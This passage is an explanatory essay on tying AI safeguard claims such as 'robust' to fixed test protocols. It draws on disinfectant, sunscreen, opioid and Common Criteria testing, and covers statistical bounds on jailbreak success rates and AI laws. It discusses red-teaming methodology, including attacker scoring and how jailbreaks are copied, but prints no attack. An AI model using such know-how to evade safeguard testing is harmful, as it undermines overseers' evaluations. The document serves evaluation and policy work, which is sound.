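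Some products failed narrowly. Under the programme's procedures, a product with two or three positive carriers out of 60 got a milder response, such as a retest or a new label, while one with four or more faced enforcement. Of the 23 failed products whose files the inspector general reviewed, 11 got the milder response. By 2014 the EPA allowed up to three positives for *Staphylococcus aureus* and six for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, so many of those 11 might have passed under the later limits.

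The change in the pass mark makes a borderline product much more likely to pass. The weak disinfectant with survivors on 5% of carriers had a 19% chance of passing a set of 60 under the old rule. Its chance would be about 65% with three positives allowed and 97% with six. The EPA had adopted a revised carrier test in 2013, so the old and new counts aren't strictly comparable. But product labels used the same word, "disinfectant", in both 1990 and 2014.

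The EPA also had trouble getting samples. Federal and state inspectors collected them until 2008, when the agency began asking manufacturers to send their own. This produced more samples at first, but the EPA could no longer prove in court where a sample had come from. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Risk-Based Strategy to Assure Continued Effectiveness of Hospital-Level Disinfectants* (2016) found that the number of hospital disinfectants tested fell from 114 in 2010 to 1 in 2015. Some manufacturers refused to take part, and EPA staff worried that others might make "special" batches for the test. A product that passed went on a public list as "Agency Confirmed Efficacy", and the EPA typically never tested it again, even though a factory fault or a change in the formula could have made it useless.

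The inspector general advised the EPA to suspend the programme. A one-time review of older products already required companies to show that their data met current standards, and the review covered far more disinfectants than a few tests a year. After the review, the EPA was to begin periodic tests of the products that mattered most to public health. The EPA suspended the old programme in November 2017 and published a draft plan in 2019 for a new one, which was due to start in 2022. EPA's *Antimicrobial Performance Evaluation Program*, a web page last updated in June 2025, still describes the plan as a draft.

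A disinfectant therefore has to pass an exact test before it goes on sale, but since 2017 the EPA has had no regular programme to check whether it would still pass. The same problem could arise with an AI model if its developer tested the safeguards at release and then adjusted them without retesting them.

### Claims that nobody at the EPA checks

The EPA routinely reviews evidence of a product's effectiveness only when the company claims that it controls pests that threaten human health. For example, the agency examines the data when a company claims that its cleaner kills the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A company that claims its cleaner kills only odour-causing bacteria must have data but doesn't normally have to submit them. The agency doesn't routinely review how well agricultural pesticides work either.

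In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to skip these reviews, and the agency did so for all agricultural pesticides the following year. It reasoned that farmers can see whether a pesticide works, that universities and government advisers can help them choose, and that a company with a bad product would lose customers. The agency also expected farmers to sue if a product failed.

The courts then made such lawsuits much harder. In three cases between 1993 and 1995, growers said that a pesticide or weedkiller had damaged their crops, and federal appeals courts rejected their claims. The judges reasoned that awarding damages would indirectly add to the label requirements in federal pesticide law, which states may not do. One court was reluctant to interfere with the EPA's "rigorous label-approval process".

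EPA's *Label Statements Involving Product Efficacy and Potential for Harm to Property* (1996) said that judges had misunderstood how the agency reviews pesticide labels. The EPA reviews an agricultural label mainly for risks to people and the environment. Two of the court cases involved directions about which crops a farmer could plant after using a weedkiller. The courts assumed that the EPA had checked whether the next crop would survive, but it had checked whether chemical residues would get into food. The notice warned growers that an approved label doesn't mean the EPA has found that a pesticide will work or that it won't damage crops.

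The EPA had relied on lawsuits to keep companies honest, but courts had blocked those lawsuits partly because they thought the EPA was policing the companies itself. In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* that federal pesticide law does not bar all such lawsuits. Readers could similarly misunderstand an AI developer's announcement that an outside body reviewed its model if they don't know which questions the reviewers examined.

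### "Water resistant (40 minutes)"

For years companies sold sunscreen as "waterproof", although it eventually washes off. The FDA's *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing; Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (2011) banned that word, along with "sweatproof" and "sunblock", because such claims overstate what a sunscreen can do. Companies may write "water resistant" on the front of the package only if they add "(40 minutes)" or "(80 minutes)", depending on the result of an immersion test.

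The test for "water resistant" sunscreen measures the sun protection factor (SPF) after immersion. SPF is the amount of ultraviolet light needed to redden protected skin divided by the amount needed to redden bare skin. Technicians apply the sunscreen to small areas of volunteers' backs and wait as long as the label instructs. For a 40-minute claim, the volunteers spend 20 minutes moving about in a pool or hot tub, rest out of the water for 15 minutes without towelling the test area, and go back in for another 20 minutes. For an 80-minute claim, they do four 20-minute sessions with rests between them. The technicians then let the skin dry, expose it to artificial sunlight and work out the SPF, which is the figure the label must give.

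Inconsistent results lower the SPF that a company can print on a sunscreen. At least ten volunteers must give valid results, and the company must subtract a margin from their average. The margin is t × s/√n, where n is the number of volunteers, s is the standard deviation of their results and t is a statistical constant, about 1.83 for ten people. If ten volunteers average 33 and s is 3, the margin is 1.7 and the company may print 31. If s is 9, the margin is 5.2 and it may print only 27. Health Canada's scale for weedkillers has no such rule for products that work well in one trial and badly in the next.

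The FDA had first proposed two terms, "water resistant" for 40 minutes and "very water resistant" for 80, with the number of minutes elsewhere on the package. It changed its mind because a swimmer can't tell from "very water resistant" how long the protection lasts. "Very" had an exact legal meaning in the proposal, but few shoppers would have known it. Both versions used the same immersion times, so the FDA's objection concerned what shoppers could learn from the front of the bottle.

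The same rule set a test for "broad spectrum", a phrase companies had used for over 20 years. In 1993 the FDA had proposed to allow it on products whose ingredients absorbed UVA, the longer-wavelength ultraviolet light that contributes to skin cancer and ageing, without requiring a particular test. In 2007 it proposed rating UVA protection with up to four stars. Nearly all of the more than 50 comments on that plan opposed the stars, many because shoppers would have to interpret them alongside the SPF number. The final rule instead has a single pass mark, which gives shoppers less detail but is easier to use. Technicians measure how much ultraviolet light the sunscreen absorbs at each wavelength and find the wavelength below which 90% of the absorption occurs. If this is at least 370 nanometres, the product qualifies as "broad spectrum".

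In the laboratory test, an SPF 15 sunscreen may screen out 93% of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, but the FDA noted that protection in actual use can be much lower, mostly because people apply too little. The rule addresses this gap through instructions to reapply after 40 or 80 minutes of swimming or sweating, immediately after towelling, and at least every two hours.

In 2016 the magazine Consumer Reports tested more than 60 sunscreens, including water-resistant ones after immersion, and measured a lower SPF than labeled in 43% of the products. It uses its own version of the protocol with fewer volunteers, so its results don't prove that any one label was illegal. But companies run the official test themselves and can sell these sunscreens without individual FDA approval, so they could test selectively, as GAO found among disinfectants.

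### "Abuse-deterrent" opioids

An extended-release painkiller contains many hours' worth of opioid, and someone who crushes the tablet can snort or inject all of it at once. The manufacturer can't remove the opioid, because patients need it for pain, but it can make the tablet hard to crush, make it turn into a thick gel in water, or add a second drug that blocks the opioid's effects if someone tampers with the tablet.

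The FDA's guidance *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids — Evaluation and Labeling* (2015) defines abuse-deterrent properties as those shown to "meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". It avoids the term "tamper-resistant", which FDA rules already use for packaging. The guidance describes four categories of study.

| Category | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Crush, grate, heat, freeze and dissolve the product | How much effort it takes to defeat it |
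| 2. Pharmacokinetic | Measure the drug in volunteers' blood after they take intact or manipulated product | Whether tampering releases the drug faster |
| 3. Abuse potential | Ask recreational drug users to rate the manipulated product, an ordinary opioid and a placebo without knowing which is which | Whether they like it less |
| 4. After marketing | Track abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths | Whether abuse fell in practice |

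The laboratory studies are adaptive tests. The FDA expects testers to know how the formulation works and to look for ways around it, starting with household tools and moving on to more elaborate methods. The guidance specifies the kinds of test in some detail, but it doesn't define "meaningfully" by a single figure that every product must reach. The FDA judges the evidence as a whole.

The wording on the label depends on which studies a company has done. With the first three categories of study, the label can say that the company expects the product to reduce abuse by a particular route, such as snorting. To say that abuse has fallen, the company needs evidence from the fourth category. Few AI developers distinguish between what they expect a safeguard to do, based on tests before release, and what it has done since.

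The best-studied example is OxyContin, an extended-release form of oxycodone. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original tablet with a crush-resistant one in August 2010, and the FDA approved abuse-deterrent labelling for it in 2013. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence. Within 21 months of the change, the share who named OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 35.6% to 12.8%. Of the interviewees who had abused both versions, 24% had found a way to defeat the new tablet, and 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

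The new tablet thus deterred people from abusing OxyContin, but many of them went on abusing opioids. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose more after 2010 in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) estimated that each prescription opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The heroin market was also changing for other reasons in those years, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In September 2020, most of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse of OxyContin, but most did not think the studies showed a reduction in overdoses.

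The safeguard worked if the endpoint is abuse of OxyContin, but the evidence suggests that it did little or no good if the endpoint is deaths from all opioids. An AI developer that measures only misuse of its own model could likewise overestimate a safeguard's benefit, because a person whom one model refuses can try another.

A change that blocks one route of abuse can also push people towards a more dangerous one. Endo Pharmaceuticals reformulated its painkiller Opana ER in 2012 to resist crushing. In 2013 the FDA decided that the evidence did not justify abuse-deterrent labelling, partly because people could still prepare the drug for injection. Many users switched from snorting it to injecting it. *HIV Infection Linked to Injection Use of Oxymorphone in Indiana* (Peters et al., 2016) describes an outbreak of 181 HIV infections in a rural community, where most of the infected people had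 injected the drug. The FDA was right to refuse the label, but the refusal only stopped Endo from claiming that the drug deterred abuse. The drug stayed on sale until the FDA asked Endo to withdraw it in 2017.

"Abuse-deterrent" describes how hard a product is to misuse, and a patient who swallows the tablets as prescribed can still become addicted. But *Primary Care Physicians' Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Prescription Opioid Abuse and Diversion* (Hwang et al., 2016) found that 46% of the American primary care doctors surveyed believed abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive than ordinary ones.

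## Writing a definition tied to a test protocol

Someone would have to write down the test that defines "robust" before a developer could use the word the way a sunscreen label uses "water resistant (40 minutes)". For an AI safeguard, the definition needs seven parts.

| Part | What it states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version, its settings and the safeguards in use | Readers apply a result from one setup to another |
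| Endpoint | The event that testers count | Testers count something other than the harm |
| Comparator | What testers compare the result with | A low failure rate looks like success even if it was just as low without the safeguard |
| Challenge | Who attacks, and with what time, knowledge and tools | A safeguard passes because nobody tried hard |
| Scoring rule | Who decides whether an attack succeeded, and which runs count | Awkward runs disappear, or another judge gets another result |
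| Threshold | The highest acceptable failure rate and the confidence required | No failures in 20 trials looks as good as no failures in 3,000 |
| Expiry | The date or change after which the claim lapses | An old result describes a model that no longer exists |

The developer has to fix all seven before the test. A threshold chosen afterwards can always sit just beyond whatever the model scored.

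### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. It isn't a safety test, but it shows how much a result can depend on the setup. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified scores of both 100% and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

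The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its own developer's tools. Both measurements are useful, but "Astra scores 100%" reports only one of them.

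In the September results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the model also used different amounts of reasoning to get the two scores most people saw, 62.7% and 99.9%, which makes them harder to compare.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, changing only the reasoning effort setting moved the score by 45 points, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapted harness, the setting had little effect on the score. Readers therefore need to know both the harness and the effort setting to interpret a reported score.

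Readers lose track of the setup. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted harness with another model's 7.8% on the standard one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% or 38.3% depending on two settings. François Chollet, who created the test series, accepts different settings if developers clearly report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each.

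For a safeguard, the configuration includes the filters, the account limits and the type of customer. Suppose a model trained to refuse gives harmful answers to 5% of attacks, and a filter blocks 90% of those answers. The product then fails on 0.5% of attacks, but it fails ten times as often for a customer whose access doesn't include the filter. OpenAI was careful to warn that its jailbreak tests of Astra left out the production classifiers.

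Such care is uncommon. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described different aspects of the work. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but 0.35 for access and resources, which includes whether the evaluators tested the model with or without its safeguards.

### What counts as a failure

For misuse, an endpoint that counts correct, usable help with a forbidden task is closer to the harm than one that counts refusals. Refusals are a poor measure of safety because a model can refuse in its first sentence and give the instructions in its second, or agree and write nonsense. However, it takes an expert to recognise correct, usable help.

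The comparator is the same model without its safeguards, given the same requests. Suppose a protected model gives no harmful help in 300 trials. If the unprotected model would have helped in 290 of them, the safeguards prevented harmful help in all 290. If it would have helped in only 3, perhaps because the tasks were too hard for it, only those 3 trials tested the safeguards. A definition can rule this out by requiring the unprotected model to help with most of the requests, much as the EPA's disinfectant test requires enough bacteria on each carrier.

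The scoring rule also has to cover runs that go wrong. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives Astra's lead as 5.5 percentage points. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its score on all 122 could have been anywhere from 46.3% to 53.7%, depending on the nine excluded tasks, and Astra's lead anywhere from 1.8 to 9.2 points.

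A developer testing a safeguard could exclude runs in which the connection dropped or an account was closed, but some of those runs might be successful attacks. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) recommend setting the exclusion rule in advance and reporting the result both for all planned cases and for the cases that testers could score. In their own experiment, 17 of 72 units had too little data to score, and they reported this as a finding in itself.

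### Grading the attacker

The claim that nobody broke a system means little without a description of who tried. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls, address this with a points system. An evaluator adds up points for what an attack requires, so harder attacks score higher. The official methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), uses five factors.

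| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, rising to 19 for more than six |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
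| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

The evaluator lists possible attacks, scores each one and tests them where necessary. The easiest attack that works limits what the developer may claim.

| Easiest successful attack | Attacker it requires | Strongest claim left |
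|---|---|---|
| 0–9 points | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Resists Basic attackers |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Resists Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Resists Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Resists High |

The methodology uses the example of a terminal that asks for a four- to six-digit number with no repeated digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible four-digit numbers, and the system forbids 14 plain sequences such as 3456, leaving 5,026. It locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes never triggers the lock. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this with no equipment, and the methodology gives the attack 1 point, though by its own table the total would be 2 if access counts as "easy" rather than unlimited. With either score,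 the terminal doesn't qualify as resistant to any attacker.

The last two factors would add few points for most AI models, because anyone can reach a public chatbot with an ordinary laptop. The score then depends on time, expertise and inside knowledge. A jailbreak that takes an expert two weeks scores 2 + 6 = 8 points, so the developer couldn't claim even Basic resistance. A jailbreak that takes three weeks scores 10, which is enough to claim Basic. To claim High resistance, the developer would need a model that withstood an expert with only public information for more than six months, because a six-month attack scores only 17 + 6 = 23. Attackers with capable AI assistants may also need less time and skill than they did a few years ago, so an old score can overstate a model's resistance.

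Jailbreaks are also easy to copy. An expert might spend a month finding one, which scores 10 points, and post it online, where a layman can paste it for a score of 0. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, partly because someone may publish a script, but then adds the scores together. For AI it would be better to publish the two scores separately. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides on applying the points to connected devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". It also notes that manufacturers often patch connected devices regularly, which they can't easily do with smartcards. An AI developer can likewise block a published jailbreak for all of its users at once, unless people have downloaded the model.

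A product with known weaknesses can pass a Common Criteria evaluation if exploiting them takes a stronger attacker than the claim covers. The evaluator lists each such attack as a residual vulnerability, with the points that rate its difficulty. The evaluator must record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. A pass covers only the level tested, and *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, explains that an evaluation at the Basic level doesn't consider attacks that need a Moderate or stronger attacker.

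According to the methodology, the points are "not mathematically proven", evaluators may adjust them for different technologies, and several weaknesses can be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026) describes a working draft of a points table for image recognition. The same committee is studying whether AI and cloud services fit the scheme's idea of a "target of evaluation", which assumes a product that a customer installs on site. This matters because an evaluator can hardly rate a product's resistance without knowing what the product includes.

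The developer shouldn't see the test requests in advance, however strong the attackers are. ARC Prize received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in its 2025 competition, so some entries would probably have done well on public tasks through luck or tuning. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers report top scores only on tasks they held back.

### How many trials

Under the Common Criteria, a product fails if one attack succeeds within the level it claims to resist. This rule suits products on which a given attack either works or doesn't. A language model can refuse a request 999 times and answer it once, so a definition for AI also needs a limit on how often attacks succeed.

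As with repeated attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure in each. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, in this case 1%.

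The bound matters most when the test is small. Zhu and Chang checked whether their method for finding faults would wrongly report one in any of 20 healthy components of a simulated system. It reported none, but the upper bound on its false-positive rate was still 13.9%, and they reported that bound rather than zero. A developer that announces "no successful attacks" after 20 trials can likewise claim only an upper bound of about 14% on the attack success rate.

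When some attacks succeed, testers look for the failure rate at which so few successes would have had only a 5% chance. For two failures in 300 trials, that means solving

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two failures. The resulting bound is about 2.1%, which is three times the observed rate of 0.67% and twice the bound that a test with no failures would have given.

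| Failures allowed | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

Requiring no failures in 299 trials keeps the test short but fails many good safeguards. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Larger tests mainly help developers whose safeguards work. With 1,049 trials and five failures allowed, the same safeguard would pass 57% of the time, while one at the 1% limit would still pass no more than 5% of the time.

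All of these figures assume independent trials, which are hard to arrange. Suppose 20 people each make 15 attempts, and all 300 fail. If attackers who know a working trick always succeed and the others never do, the test has sampled only 20 attackers, and the bound is 13.9% of attackers rather than 1% of attempts. For the same reason, Zhu and Chang calculated their bound from the 20 components in their experiment rather than its 21,600 rows of data. The bound also applies only to the kind of attacker tested, so 3,000 failed attempts by beginners don't support any claim about experts.

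### A grader that misses failures

If the program that grades the answers catches 80% of successful attacks, testers can estimate the true success rate by dividing the measured rate by 0.8. They can also divide the upper bound by 0.8.

| | Perfect grader | Grader that misses one failure in five |
|---|---|---|
| Bound after 0 reported failures in 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Bound after 2 reported failures in 300 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
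| Clean trials needed to support 1% | 299 | 373 |
| Clean trials needed to support 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

A developer with 300 clean trials and this grader therefore can't claim a failure rate below 1%, although the raw result seems to support it.

The 80% catch rate is itself an estimate. If testers gave the grader 50 known harmful answers and it caught 40, its true catch rate could be as low as about 68%, and the bound after 300 clean trials would rise to about 1.5%. That bound has only 90% confidence because it combines two 95% limits, one on the catch rate and one on the failure rate. Checking the grader on 1,000 known harmful answers would remove most of this uncertainty.

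The division also assumes that the grader misses every kind of harm equally often. A grader that catches all weapons instructions and no misinformation might have an 80% catch rate on the checking set. If attackers asked only for misinformation, it would report no failures, and dividing by 0.8 would still give zero. Testers need a catch rate for each kind of harm that the claim covers.

False alarms are easier to deal with, because a good safeguard produces few flagged answers and people can read them all.

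### When the claim lapses

A test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Staufer and colleagues want evaluation reports to state what would make them obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a change in how people use it.

A new model version needs a new test. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI noticed the models' weaker resistance to jailbreaks and then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A claim about GPT-6 Astra would not have carried over to its successor, and a test of GPT-6.2 run before the adjustment would have measured a model that OpenAI didn't release.

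A fixed date for retesting is also necessary, because attackers improve even when the model stays the same. Monitoring can prompt developers to test sooner, but an alarm doesn't prove that a safeguard has failed. Zhu and Chang ran a detector on 45 datasets from a simulated system without faults, and it raised 29 alarms, all in conditions that differed from those in its training data. They treat such an alarm as a reason to measure again. Likewise, if the requests reaching a chatbot suddenly look different from those in the test, the developer should rerun the test before repeating the claim.

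### A sample definition

The following definition of "robust to misuse attempts" is an illustration. No developer or regulator uses it, and anyone adopting it would have to justify each figure.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The released version, with the settings and safeguards that its least protected customers get |
| Endpoint | Correct, usable help with a task on a published list of forbidden kinds of task |
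| Comparator | The same model without safeguards, which must help with at least 90% of the test tasks |
| Challenge | 1,400 automated attackers, each with a different secret task, a description of the safeguards and up to 100 messages, plus a team of human experts who look for reusable attacks |
| Scoring rule | An attacker succeeds if any answer meets the endpoint. A program flags answers, experts confirm them, and interrupted runs count as successes. Testers measure the program's catch rate on at least 1,000 known successes |
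| Threshold | A 95% upper bound of at most 1% on the share of attackers who succeed, corrected for missed successes, and no reusable attack that scores below 14 points |
| Expiry | After six months, after any change to the model or its safeguards, or when someone publishes an attack that works |

The developer would have to write "robust to misuse attempts (1%, Enhanced-Basic)", so that readers could see both limits. The automated attackers learn nothing from one another, so the 1,400 trials are close to independent. Each attacker gets 100 messages, and the 1% limit applies to a persistent attacker's whole attempt rather than to each message. The protocol includes human experts because automated attackers may all overlook the same weakness.

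### A narrow pass and a narrow fail

Imagine two models, A and B. Without safeguards, each helps with 93% of the tasks, so both meet the comparator rule. The grading program catches 80% of successful attacks.

Five of the 1,400 attackers succeed against A, which is 0.36%, or 0.45% after the correction for missed successes. The upper bound is 0.94%, so A meets the 1% limit. The human team's easiest reusable attack took one expert a month, which scores 4 points for time and 6 for expertise, and used purpose-built attack scripts. The Common Criteria class "simple attack scripts" as standard equipment, which scores 0 points, and "more extensive" ones as specialised, which scores 4. The attack therefore scores 14 and A passes if the evaluator decides that the scripts were extensive; otherwise it scores 10 and A fails. Even with a protocol this detailed, whether the term applies can depend on one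 evaluator's judgement.

Six attackers succeed against B, and the human team finds no reusable attack below 14 points. The upper bound on B's failure rate is 1.06%, above the 1% limit, so B fails. The best estimate of the rate is 0.54%, however, and the results don't establish whether the true rate is above or below 1%. B's developer could still publish the count and the bound without using the word "robust".

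A and B may be equally good. If both had a true failure rate of 0.5%, each would have about a 51% chance of passing, so it would be no surprise if one passed and the other failed. B's developer might then be tempted to repeat the test until the model passed, as disinfectant makers could. Three attempts would give it an 88% chance of passing at least once.

A fairer rule is to add the results of the two runs together. If five attackers succeeded in a second run of 1,400, B would have 11 successes in 2,800 trials and a bound of about 0.81%, which is within the limit. The protocol would have to provide for the second run in advance and set a slightly stricter limit for both runs, because the second run would also give a model with a true rate above 1% another chance to pass.

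## What AI laws and standards define

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois use efficacy terms such as "robustness", "adequacy" and "effectiveness", but none of them sets a test result that a safeguard must reach. A developer can tell from the text of the American laws whether they apply to it and how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

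### "An appropriate level" in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes programs for screening job applicants. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act's list of definitions does not include "robustness" or "appropriate".

The required level of resilience also varies within the article. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. It "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, although the technical measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 4% of applicants whose files contain formatting errors, and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) could cut this to 1% with another year of work. A regulator might accept 4% as an appropriate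 level, but the program would hardly be "as resilient as possible" if 1% is achievable. If "shall be resilient" meant that no attack may ever succeed, few providers could sell their systems.

Article 15 names technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A backup helps when a server breaks down, but it does little against an applicant who has found a hidden phrase that makes the program approve any file, because a second copy would approve the file too.

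The article's second paragraph could lead to a test protocol. It requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", but it sets no deadline and doesn't oblige providers to use the benchmarks. A compulsory benchmark would let buyers compare a program that scored 96 with one that scored 91, but someone would still have to decide which scores are "appropriate".

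The EU AI Act's rules are a little tighter for accuracy than for robustness, since providers must declare both the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the level of robustness that the provider tested, but the provider chooses how to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the provisions to narrow the gap between the legal terms and machine-learning research. Until that gap is closed, providers of most high-risk systems first judge for themselves whether their systems meet the requirements, and national authorities can challenge that judgement later.

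### "Acceptable" in the EU code of practice

The models behind chatbots come under a different part of the Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models.

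Companies that sign the code commit to ensuring that systemic risks are "acceptable". Before they release a model, they identify its risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. Each company writes its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which it must describe and justify in a safety framework that it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Two companies could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same test result and both comply with the code, provided they could justify their criteria.

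The code defines some of its terms in a glossary, including "appropriate", which means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by established methods or newer ones. Measure 5.1, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, requires safeguards that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle" so that the risks are acceptable. An appropriate safeguard is therefore one that brings the risk below a limit the company chose. The measure also requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks, but sets no maximum attack success rate.

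The code leaves a similar gap where it requires a "high-level description" of a company's safety measures. When METR (2025) wrote a template for frameworks that follow the code, it had to add a note that begins "We interpret this requirement to include".

The code is more definite about when a judgement expires. Companies must review their framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate, for instance because safeguards have become "materially less effective". A company can notice such a decline only if it measured effectiveness at the start and can repeat the measurement. This gives companies a practical reason to adopt a fixed measurement protocol, though the code doesn't prescribe a particular one.

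The code has substance despite its vague terms. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The AI Office can also disagree with a company's conclusion, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### "Adequacy" and "effectiveness" in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish what they do. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a safety framework that describes how they approach "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model, and using outsiders to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". SB 53 defines none of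 these efficacy terms. The clause on adequacy covers how a developer conducts the review and sets no standard for the result, so a developer could satisfy it by writing that a committee of its executives decides whether mitigations are adequate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to mitigate it "in any way". The statute contains no such duty, but developers have to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous model would bind the company that made it. This gives developers a reason to prefer loose words like "adequate", because exact promises are easier to break.

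The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch" compared with an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. The Legislature wrote in its findings that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or their management of it, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the state's Attorney General enforces the rule.

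Suppose a developer announces that it has "mitigated" the risk of its model helping with biological weapons, and testers then find that the safeguards stop only a tenth of the dangerous answers. The announcement is still true if "mitigated" means that safeguards were applied, or even that the risk was reduced. To win, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the word misled readers and that the developer had no reasonable basis for using it. If the developer had tied the word to a published test, the Attorney General could simply compare the claim with the results.

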